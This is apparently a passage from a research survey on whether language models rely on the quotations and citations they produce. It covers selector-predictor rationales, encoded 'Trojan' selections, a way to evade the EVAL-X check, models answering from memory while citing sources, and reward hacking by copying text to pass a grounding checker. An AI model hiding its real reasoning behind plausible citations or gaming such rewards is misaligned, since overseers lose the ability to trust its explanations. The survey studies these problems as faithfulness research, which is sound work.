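Qwen 2.5-3B still needed the reasoning steps to reach an answer when it was writing the solution itself. Garcia stopped the model partway through its own solutions and asked for an answer. After the first step, it could answer fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved. Once a finished solution was in its context, however, it could skip the steps and read the answer from the last line.

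In Garcia's test, a wrong answer line had less effect on larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, in which Qwen3-32B repeated the stale conclusion in 65.6% of HotpotQA conflicts and 73.9% of MuSiQue conflicts. The models and tasks differ, but the location of the contradiction may also matter. Garcia's test put the correct steps right next to the wrong answer, so a model could detect the mismatch. A stale trace is usually consistent from start to finish, and only the source contradicts it. A misquoted number followed by correct arithmetic would be just as consistent. A larger model may be good at detecting contradictions within its reasoning and still fail to check that reasoning against the source.

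Garcia's experiment that comes closest to testing quotation used 60 synthetic problems. In their worked solutions, the early steps extract the relevant quantities, later steps calculate with them, and no line states the final answer. With no answer to copy, Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, depended heavily on the extracted quantities. Corrupting the early steps cut its accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70.0%. The model got 23.3% right with no worked solution, so false early steps were worse than no help.

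But the model had not extracted those quantities itself, because the solutions came with the problems. Garcia also measured whether the answers became wrong, not whether they matched what the altered quantities would give. In the trial example, if the quotation were changed to 90, a model that answered 150 would be using the quotation, but one that answered 165 might only be confused.

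## Does showing the answering model only the quotations guarantee faithfulness?

Showing the answering model only the quotations does not guarantee faithfulness. It only prevents the model from reading the rest of the source directly. The component that chose the quotations has still read the whole source, and its selection can pass on a decision it has already made. The answering model can also use knowledge stored in its parameters.

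### Selecting words and predicting from them

The design comes from research on small text classifiers. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, predicted the ratings in beer reviews using two neural networks, which later researchers usually call the selector and the predictor. The selector reads the whole review and picks out a few words. The predictor receives only those words and predicts the rating for one aspect of the beer. If the review gives the beer five stars for looks, the words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

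The training data contained ratings but no marked words. Lei and colleagues trained both networks together to minimize

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected text)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training favors short selections and unbroken phrases. A selection therefore has to be short but still enough to predict the rating.

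The selector usually found the right part of the review. When it selected about 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. A comparison method based on attention weights reached 80.6%.

### Why FRESH trains the parts separately

A word is either selected or not, so training can't adjust the selection gradually. Lei and colleagues had the selector sample different selections and learn from how well each one worked, which makes training unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues ran this method on film-review sentences in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), and its macro-F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point. The method also needed a long search for good settings.

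Their alternative, FRESH, has three parts:

1. A support model learns to predict labels from the full text. Software uses it to give every word an importance score.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch, up to a fixed length.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracts alone and makes the final prediction from them.

The importance scores don't have to explain the support model correctly, because that model doesn't make the final prediction. The table shows the average macro-F1 of the best version of each method:

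| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies (full film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost little accuracy except on SST, where the texts average only 17 words. The extractor is trained separately and gets no feedback from the final classifier, so the two can't adapt to each other. But the support model learned from the same labels, so its predicted answer can still influence the extract.

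### What the design guarantees

In the earlier notation, a quote-first answer has the probability P(a | x, d, q), where x is the question, d the source and q the quoted text. In the strict design,

P(a | x, d, q) = P(a | x, q)

Once the quotations are fixed, changing the rest of the source cannot change the answer. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion".

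The predictor in Lei and colleagues' design sees only the selected words, but q depends on all of d, so an unselected sentence can still affect the answer by changing what the selector picks. Researchers often make a stronger claim about such designs. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes this one as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification", which is true in the sense that the predictor had no other words to use. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular extract or how the classifier used it.

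### Selections that work as a code

Suppose a system classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its selector learns to highlight a comma in positive reviews and a period in negative ones:

| Review | Highlighted text | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb, and the story never dragged. | , | Positive |
| The plot was thin, and the ending made no sense. | . | Negative |

The selector infers the label from words like "superb", and the predictor only has to decode the punctuation. The system could be as accurate as a classifier that reads the whole review. It would even pass a test that edits the highlighted text, since changing the comma to a period would reverse the prediction. The comma produces the final prediction but doesn't explain why the review is positive.

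Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation, meaning that the highlighted text carries information in a way its reader would not expect. The position of the highlight or the number of capital letters could also carry the information.

Joint training can reward such codes, because it favors any short selection that leads to the right label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this for a family of similar methods in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are possible labels, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one part. In their demonstration with handwritten digits, the selector gave the predictor only one pixel, and the predictor identified the digit from that pixel's location with 96% accuracy.

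Text classifiers can do something similar. In an example that Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, a trained selector chose only a period from a positive review of a beer's appearance. To look for codes more broadly, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision using only the positions of the highlighted words. On the IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier was also less accurate for FRESH on news topics, but more accurate on clinical trials. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these results don't prove that the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may tend to put praise and criticism in different places.

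One way to detect a code is to give the selection to a model that hasn't learned the code. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on random parts of the input, then checks whether that model can predict the label from the selection. The single pixel would fail this test. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way around it, which is to encode predictions using words that are statistically associated with each label. On film reviews, the EVAL-X model reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such words, enough to pass.

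### A selector that has already decided

Sensible words can hide a selector's decision more effectively than punctuation can. Jacovi and Goldberg call this problem the dominant selector. They imagine a review that describes an interesting film about the history of Iran and adds that the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned a prejudice from its training data and classifies the review as negative because it mentions Iran. It has also learned to select the kinds of words people highlight, so it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor labels the review negative. To a user, this would look like an understandable mistake about one word. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, which would reveal the real cause.

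The same thing could happen with quotations. Suppose that, according to the trial report, 60 people had stopped attending by week 12 but only 50 had formally withdrawn. A selector that has memorized the published figure of 180 might quote the 60 because it leads to that figure. The answering model would then subtract correctly and get 180. Its answer would depend on the quotation, but the selector would have used the memorized figure to choose that quotation.

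Jacovi and Goldberg propose dropping the claim that selection comes before the decision. In their "predict-select-verify" method, a model decides from the full text, a selector finds a passage, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from that passage alone. The passage then counts as evidence for the decision, without any claim that it was the only influence.

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that a model may behave arbitrarily on fragments unlike its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly highlighted text in training. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction, but they argue that a selection explains a decision only if people can understand how the selector chose the text.

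### Testing whether people understand the selector

Zheng and colleagues tested this with two systems trained to sort film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. One used Lei and colleagues' method. The other gave words graded weights, and the researchers counted any word with a weight above zero as selected. The experiment had three steps:

1. Software replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative".
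2. The researchers kept the cases in which the system's prediction stayed the same.
3. They compared the words selected before and after the change.

In a human check of 100 word replacements, 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and the same selected words were still adequate evidence in all 91. A selector that only gathered evidence should therefore have kept nearly the same selections. But the selection changed in 22.6% of cases with Lei and colleagues' method and 33.5% with graded weights. In the graded system, over 70% of the changes were to words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away from it.

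The researchers then showed graduate students with machine learning experience ten of a system's selections. The students had to match selections to the original and reworded versions of 20 more sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what they would have got by guessing.

These results show that the selectors were hard to predict, but they don't establish that the selectors were encoding answers in their choice of words. Two different selections can both be good evidence, and the human study was small. Neither system was very accurate, at 43.3% and 47.3%. Zheng and colleagues' more general argument doesn't depend on the experiment. They describe a selector that picks the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. The predictor could match an ordinary classifier's accuracy by counting the selected words, even though those words would explain nothing.

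### Attribute First, then Generate

*Attribute First, then Generate* applies the idea to language models that write answers and summaries. It has three steps:

1. **Selection.** The model copies relevant passages from the documents. Software discards any that it can't find in the source.
2. **Planning.** The model groups the passages, with one group for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
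3. **Writing.** The model writes one sentence at a time, and the passages in that sentence's group become its citations.

In the paper's notation, the model writes each sentence according to

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁ … sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

where s₁ to sᵢ are the earlier sentences and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of passages. This looks like the strict design, because the documents don't appear in the formula. In the prompted version, however, the model sees the selected passages marked within the surrounding text. The prompt tells it to cover "all and only" the marked passages, but it can read the rest. For the fine-tuned version, the paper describes an input of selected passages alone, while its worked examples again include the text around them.

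Human raters compared a variant that plans and writes in one step with the ALCE method, which cites whole documents. Both used Google's Gemini Pro:

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Checking time | Average cited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
| Questions, Attribute First | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |
| Summaries, ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
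| Summaries, Attribute First | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |

The shorter citations made answers much quicker to check. They supported more of the sentences in answers to questions but fewer of those in summaries, where ALCE had the advantage of citing whole articles. The test had only 45 questions, and agreement among raters was fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Of 109 sentences that raters judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in or next to the sentence containing the selected passage. The researchers concluded that Gemini mostly added details from the surrounding text. A model shown only the quotations couldn't do that, but it could still add some of the same details from memory. For example, one summary mentions "Obama's campaign finance report", while the cited passage refers only to "the president's". Gemini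 could have found the name in the surrounding text or already known it.

ReClaim's two-model version comes closer to the strict design because its claim model is never given the passages. LLMQuoter also comes closer, since its accuracy results came from models given only quotations.

### Memory and missing context

Even when the answering model sees only the quotations, it can fill gaps in them with what it learned in training. This was less of a problem for the early classifiers, which predicted beer ratings from reviews, because a beer's rating is hard to know without reading the review.

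In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model tested did better than chance at fact-checking when it saw only the claim and no evidence. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset, but only modestly on another. Some of the success without evidence may come from clues in how the claims are worded rather than from knowledge of the facts.

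Under the strict design, the answering model also cannot notice what a quotation leaves out, as it might if it had the full report. Suppose the sentence after "60 dropped out before week 12" says that 12 of them had returned by then. If the selector omits that sentence, the model will subtract correctly and answer 180. That answer would be faithful to an exact quotation but wrong, because 192 people were taking part at week 12.

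Jethani and colleagues identified a related problem, in which a selector leaves out the information that determines which evidence is relevant. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage shows whether a patient with chest pain needs a heart scan or a chest X-ray, and that image then predicts the risk of death. A selector can read the blood test and pass on only the right image, even though the test mattered for every patient. Similarly, a selector might read a footnote saying which of two tables applies and then quote only that table.

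Incomplete evidence can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested this with 160 questions that each required three facts. With retrieved passages in the context, giving the model one of the facts raised the paper's score for confident fabrication from 0.613 to 0.656. Without the passages, the same fact lowered the score from 0.594 to 0.534. The researchers suggest that the passages made the invented steps look plausible. A strict design might avoid this effect by removing the other passages, but these differences in score are small.

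### Three checks on the answering model

A developer can test for memory by keeping the question the same and changing the quotation. In the trial example, the results would be:

| Quotation supplied | Answer from the quotation | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with 240 enrolled and 60 dropouts | 180 | 180 |
| None | No answer, or a guess | 180 |
| One from an unrelated question | No answer, or a guess | 180 |
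| A counterfactual version with 90 dropouts | 150 | 180 |

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses the check with no quotation to estimate how often a model can answer from memory or by guessing, and compares the result with a condition in which the model sees only the correct evidence. When the model answers a question correctly in both conditions, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the evidence, because a model that can answer from memory may still use a quotation when it has one.

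Replacing the quotation with one from another question tests whether its content matters. Having any quotation at all might make a model more willing to answer, as Anthropic's added sentence seems to have done with Claude 2.1. If accuracy is as high with unrelated quotations as with the right ones, their content isn't contributing. If accuracy with unrelated quotations is lower than with none, the unrelated text may have confused the model, so a developer needs to test both conditions.

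The counterfactual quotation is the most informative of the three because the quotation and the model's memory lead to different answers. It is also easier to interpret here than in a quote-first response, because the original source isn't in the context to contradict it. As with edited sources, though, an answer of 180 might mean only that the model relied on memory when the two disagreed.

None of these checks measures memory alone. *DisentQA* (2022) describes models trained to give a separate answer using only their own knowledge, but those answers still changed with the context. The answers were slightly less accurate with a random passage than with none, and some models seemed to pick up hints from counterfactual passages.

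The checks also can't detect a dominant selector, because they replace the text it chose. In the trial example, the answering model could pass all three checks even if the selector had quoted the 60 only because it would lead to a remembered 180. To test the selector, a developer has to change parts of the source that the selector did not quote, as with "Iran" and "Hawaii", and see whether it chooses different text.

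## Can models be trained to rely on the evidence they quote?

Training can make a model choose better quotations and follow its context more often when the context contradicts information stored in its weights. Neither result shows that the model's answer depends on the words it quotes, and nobody seems to have tested this by altering a trained model's quotations.

The training methods differ mainly in what they reward. Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement in the citations of search agents trained mainly to give correct answers. Other methods also reward the evidence.

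### Quoting inside the reasoning trace

In *REFACT*, Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to copy facts from a long context into their reasoning. The model puts each copied fact between numbered evidence tags mid-sentence and continues from there. In one example, the task is to name the body of water near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The trained model quotes a line saying Mills was born in Deptford, then one placing Deptford on the south bank of the Thames, and answers "River Thames". Without this training, the model found the same two facts but kept searching and answered "Deptford Creek".

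The training has five steps:

1. Gemini 3.1, a much stronger model, receives a question, its passages and the supporting facts that annotators have marked. It writes a reasoning trace with quotations. The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.
2. The researchers keep the trace only if it passes four checks, which later become the rewards.
3. Software hides the passages inside unrelated novels and journal articles, which makes contexts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.
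4. The small model learns to imitate the traces when it has only the question and the long context.
5. In reinforcement learning, the small model writes four responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The score is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.1 × traceability + 0.3 × answerability

Format means the tags are complete and correctly numbered, and accuracy means the final answer matches the reference. Traceability means all the quoted text appears in the supporting facts, which is stricter than verbatim accuracy because an exact quotation of an irrelevant sentence would fail. Answerability means GPT-4o reaches the correct answer from the quotations alone.

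If each part scores either 0 or 1, four responses to the question about the trial would earn the following:

| Quotation in the trace | Source of the answer | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | Subtraction | 180 | 1.0 |
| The full sentence | Memory | 180 | 1.0 |
| "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | Memory | 180 | 0.7 |
| The sentence with 50 instead of 60 | Subtraction | 190 | 0.1 |

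An insufficient or altered quotation lowers the reward, but a model that answers from memory can still earn the full reward if its trace contains the right sentence. Answerability depends on whether GPT-4o can answer the question from the quotation, and the model in training may have reached its answer another way. GPT-4o may also already know some of the answers, because both sets of questions come from Wikipedia, so even an insufficient quotation could pass.

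### Exact quotations and sufficient ones

Jin and colleagues ran an ablation, adding parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. They used LongBench, a collection of questions about long documents, and LV-Eval, which asks the same questions with contexts of different lengths. The table gives the average F1 between the model's answers and the reference answers:

| Training | LongBench, 4B | LongBench, 8B | LV-Eval, 4B | LV-Eval, 8B |
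|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
| Imitating reference answers only | 52.2 | 56.3 | 36.8 | 42.6 |
| Imitating traces with quotations | 54.1 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 47.3 |
| Then rewards for format and accuracy | 54.8 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| The same, plus traceability | 54.4 | 56.5 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus traceability and answerability | 55.3 | 58.4 | 41.9 | 49.1 |

Adding the traceability reward alone lowered the average score in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 1.1 points in the other, Qwen3-4B on LV-Eval. Adding the answerability reward as well gave the best average in all four. This makes sense because a model can satisfy traceability by copying "The trial enrolled 240 adults" and nothing else, even if that doesn't answer the question.

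However, the two evidence rewards together added only 0.5 to 2.1 points to the scores reached with the format and accuracy rewards alone. The researchers did not test answerability without traceability, so the ablation can't show whether traceability contributes anything. On LongBench v2, a harder set of questions, the full method left accuracy almost unchanged (27.6% against 27.7% for the smaller model, and 35.4% against 35.9% for the larger one), although the responses were much shorter.

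The quotations themselves improved more clearly. On LongBench, the F1 between the 8B model's quotations and the annotated facts rose from 41.2 to 51.0, and the model quoted an average of 7 facts per trace, down from 22.

Rewarding citations does not always improve a system's overall performance. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers split its training into two runs halfway through, one with a citation reward and one without. The run with the reward averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the run without it.

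Rewarding a model for supported sentences can even make its answers much worse. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of its sentences that an automatic checker found supported by the passages. On the ASQA questions, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the share of words copied from the passages also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%, because copied sentences almost always pass the checker. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of correct short answers included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

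Their alternative gives credit only to sentences that the model writes in its own words, that the passages support, and that say more than the question already does. Across 20 combinations of models and datasets, the error rate in such sentences was a median of 38% lower, and the number of supported ones was a median of 46% higher. This scoring removes the incentive to copy, but a sentence the model writes from memory still gets full credit if a passage happens to support it.

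### CARE and LongFaith

An earlier method, CARE, also trains models to retrieve passages from their own context while they reason. In *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for HotpotQA questions and kept those that reached the right answer. They noted that some of those answers might have come from the model's memory, so they had a second model work the annotated supporting facts into each trace and used software to put retrieval tags around the facts. This produced 7,739 examples for models to imitate.

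In the reinforcement stage, accuracy counts for 70% of CARE's reward, format for 10% and retrieval for 20%. The model earns the retrieval reward if it uses the tags and everything inside them appears in the context, so an exact copy of an irrelevant sentence would qualify. CARE needs annotated evidence only in the first stage, which makes it easier to train on new questions.

In CARE's ablation with Qwen2.5 7B, this loose retrieval reward raised the average score across five sets of questions from 54.39 to 56.24. The gain may have come partly from quoting at all, rather than from quoting exactly, which could explain the apparent conflict with the ReFact result. Without the retrieval reward, nothing in CARE's reinforcement stage encouraged the model to keep quoting. In ReFact, by contrast, the format reward already covered the evidence tags, so adding traceability changed only which text the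 model should put in them.

*LongFaith* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to cite documents by number as it reasons, without copying their text. A language model wrote the training examples from the question, the supporting documents and the correct answer. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B imitates these examples. In another, it learns to prefer them over three kinds of flawed reasoning: reasoning written without the correct answer as a guide, without citations, or without the documents.

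Dropping the citations from the examples that LongFaith trains models to imitate made little difference. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 40.6% to 40.2% on MuSiQue, from 53.6% to 52.0% on HotpotQA and from 55.4% to 51.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Accuracy on MuSiQue fell much further, to 20.0%, when the language model had written the examples without any documents. Most of LongFaith's benefit on MuSiQue seems to come from better examples of reasoning, and only a little from the citation marks.

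### When the context contradicts memory

Models can answer accurately from memory, so ConFiQA tests them on passages that contradict what they remember. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the test in *Context-DPO* from facts about well-known people, places and other subjects, which models are likely to remember. GPT-4 wrote a passage containing each fact, and software replaced the key name with another of the same type. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American.

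ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 questions each. Single-hop questions need one fact, which the passage contradicts. Multi-hop questions need a chain of two to four facts, one of which is altered. In the multiple-conflict part, every fact in the chain is false. A response counts as reverting to memory if it gives the real-world answer instead of the one in the context.

Jin and colleagues used ConFiQA to compare ReFact with CARE, LongFaith and LongAlign, which trains models on varied long-document tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that reverted to memory:

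| Training | Single-hop, 4B | Multi-hop, 4B | Multiple conflicts, 4B | Single-hop, 8B | Multi-hop, 8B | Multiple conflicts, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 22.3 | 15.8 |
| LongAlign | 16.7 | 19.9 | 14.9 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 15.3 |
| LongFaith | 14.2 | 18.1 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 14.0 |
| CARE | 12.8 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| ReFact | 11.6 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 11.7 |

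ReFact had the lowest rate in every column, but CARE achieved most of ReFact's single-hop gain over the untrained 4B model. On multi-hop questions with the 8B model, LongFaith came within 0.1 points of ReFact without quoting anything.

CARE also beat ReFact on some measures. With Qwen3-8B, it gave exactly the context's answer for 67.4% of single-hop questions (65.6% for ReFact) and 65.1% of multi-hop questions (64.2% for ReFact). ReFact scored higher on a looser measure of preference for the context's answer, so its responses may have contained that answer in different words. With the same model, CARE was also more accurate on LongBench's MuSiQue questions, where the context isn't counterfactual (53.3 against 51.5).

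LongAlign's small effect suggests that training on long documents isn't enough. But the methods used different training examples, so we can't attribute the rest of the difference entirely to quoting.

A model can also learn to follow its context without quoting. Bi and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train models on pairs of responses to ConFiQA passages, which contain altered facts. The preferred response reasoned from the altered facts and the other from the real ones, and neither had to copy text from the passage. On single-hop questions, this training cut Llama 2 7B's rate of reverting to memory from 25.6% to 3.3%. Training it to imitate only the preferred responses lowered the rate to just 25.2%, so the model seems to have needed the contrast between the two kinds of response.

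That training used the same kind of passage as the test, which probably made the improvement larger. But the rate also fell from 40.9% to 1.4% on altered passages from Natural Questions, a different collection. These figures aren't directly comparable with ReFact's because the models and prompts differ. They do show that models can get much better at following the context without quoting it.

Training a model to copy more from its context may still help. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, starting from Mistral 7B, this method did better than Context-DPO on ConFiQA's multiple-conflict questions, even though only Context-DPO had trained on ConFiQA. But learning to copy could also make a model rely more on its context in general, whether or not it uses the particular words it copies.

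Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their models and found that, on ConFiQA, ReFact reduced activity in a group of layers that earlier research had linked to recalling stored facts. This is consistent with less reliance on memory, but the model could have taken the answer straight from the passage rather than from its quotation.

### Rewarding a citation for its effect on the answer

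SelfCite comes closer to rewarding causal use because it measures how the model's own answer depends on the cited text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, have a model write a statement followed by the numbers of the sentences it is citing. Software then computes the probability of the same statement with only those sentences in the context, and again with everything except those sentences:

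reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything else)

The reward combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier trial example, the answer had a probability of 0.88 given only the sentence about dropouts and 0.85 without that sentence, so the reward is log(0.88 ÷ 0.85), or about 0.03. If the model could find the answer only in that sentence, the probability without it might fall to 0.05, and the reward would be about 2.87. Citing a sentence for a remembered answer therefore brings very little reward, even if the sentence fully supports the answer. ReFact's reward would not distinguish between these cases.

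Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to cite. First, the model proposed up to ten citations for each statement, and software kept the one with the highest reward. Second, they trained the model to prefer these winning citations to its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The table gives the average citation F1 on five kinds of long-document task:

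| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Both | 79.1 |

The winning citations in the training pairs tended to be slightly longer than the losing ones, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. On HotpotQA, training on the unadjusted pairs nearly doubled the average citation length and lowered F1 from 64.1 to 60.5. Adding nearby sentences to the losing citations until both were the same length fixed this and raised F1 to 71.5.

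The results measure causal use less directly than the reward does. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements, so a higher F1 doesn't directly show that the model cites the sentences it used. The training also compares citations only for the same statement. It can teach a model to cite more influential sentences, but it doesn't reward answering from the document over answering from memory. Answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6% to 69.8%.

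Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also train a model to report its sources without changing how it answers, in *Did the Model Use That?*. Their method, CREDIT, has the model answer once with a piece of outside information, such as a retrieved passage, and four times without it. The passage counts as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the passage is present, but at most once in the four attempts without it. The passage doesn't count as influential if the model gives that answer in at least three of those four attempts. Software then rewrites only the last line of the original response to name the passage or write "none", and the model trains on the result.

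For Qwen3-8B, this raised the balanced accuracy of those statements about user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance. Training with shuffled labels left accuracy at chance, so the model trained on the correct labels learned more than the format. A user could then see when an answer came from memory, which would expose post-rationalization but not prevent it. However, CREDIT works with whole pieces of information, so it doesn't show whether the model used one quotation rather than another sentence in the same passage.

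### Changing the quotation in a trained model

ConFiQA, like most tests with edited documents, alters only the source. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) also tests an agent by deleting or editing its source evidence. In an example the paper gives as an illustration, the passage giving a museum founder's birthplace was deleted, and the agent replied that the evidence did not include it. The example doesn't involve changing a quotation the agent had already copied.

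A ConFiQA passage would suit a test that edits only the quotation, because one edit would distinguish three possible sources of the answer. Suppose the passage says that Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United States, ReFact's model copies those words into an evidence tag, and a researcher changes the copy to "Canada". An answer of "Canada" would show that the model used the quotation, "United States" would suggest that it returned to the passage, and "United Kingdom" would suggest that it answered from memory.

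The researcher would also need to test the same altered quotations on the untrained model and on a model trained on the same questions without evidence tags. Li and colleagues found that models with no such training often followed a false conclusion in their reasoning, so the untrained model might answer "Canada" nearly as often as the trained one. If it did, ReFact's better results on ConFiQA would need another explanation, such as better selection of quotations or more trust in the context. The researcher could conclude that the quotation training made the answer depend more on the quoted words only if the trained model followed the altered quotations more often than both of the other models.

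SelfCite needs a different test, because its model writes the citation after the statement. A researcher could remove the cited sentences from new documents and see whether this changes the model's answers more often after training than before. The researcher would have to remove the same sentences for both versions of the model, because otherwise the answers might change more often only because the trained model chooses better citations, and not because it depends more on the document.

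Such a test could be turned into a training reward. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) comes close by rewarding agents whose actions change when software masks evidence in their context. The choice of text to mask matters a great deal. Agents trained with random text of the same length masked instead scored only 2.1 on a measure of how much more they depended on useful evidence than on irrelevant text.

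Rewarding models for relying on their written reasoning can also make that reasoning worse. According to *CRoS* (2026), rewards based on cutting a trace short led models to write less informative traces, and a reward based on inserting errors made them explore less and correct themselves less often. A reward for following altered quotations could do similar harm, because it would penalize a model that noticed "Canada" was wrong and went back to the passage.
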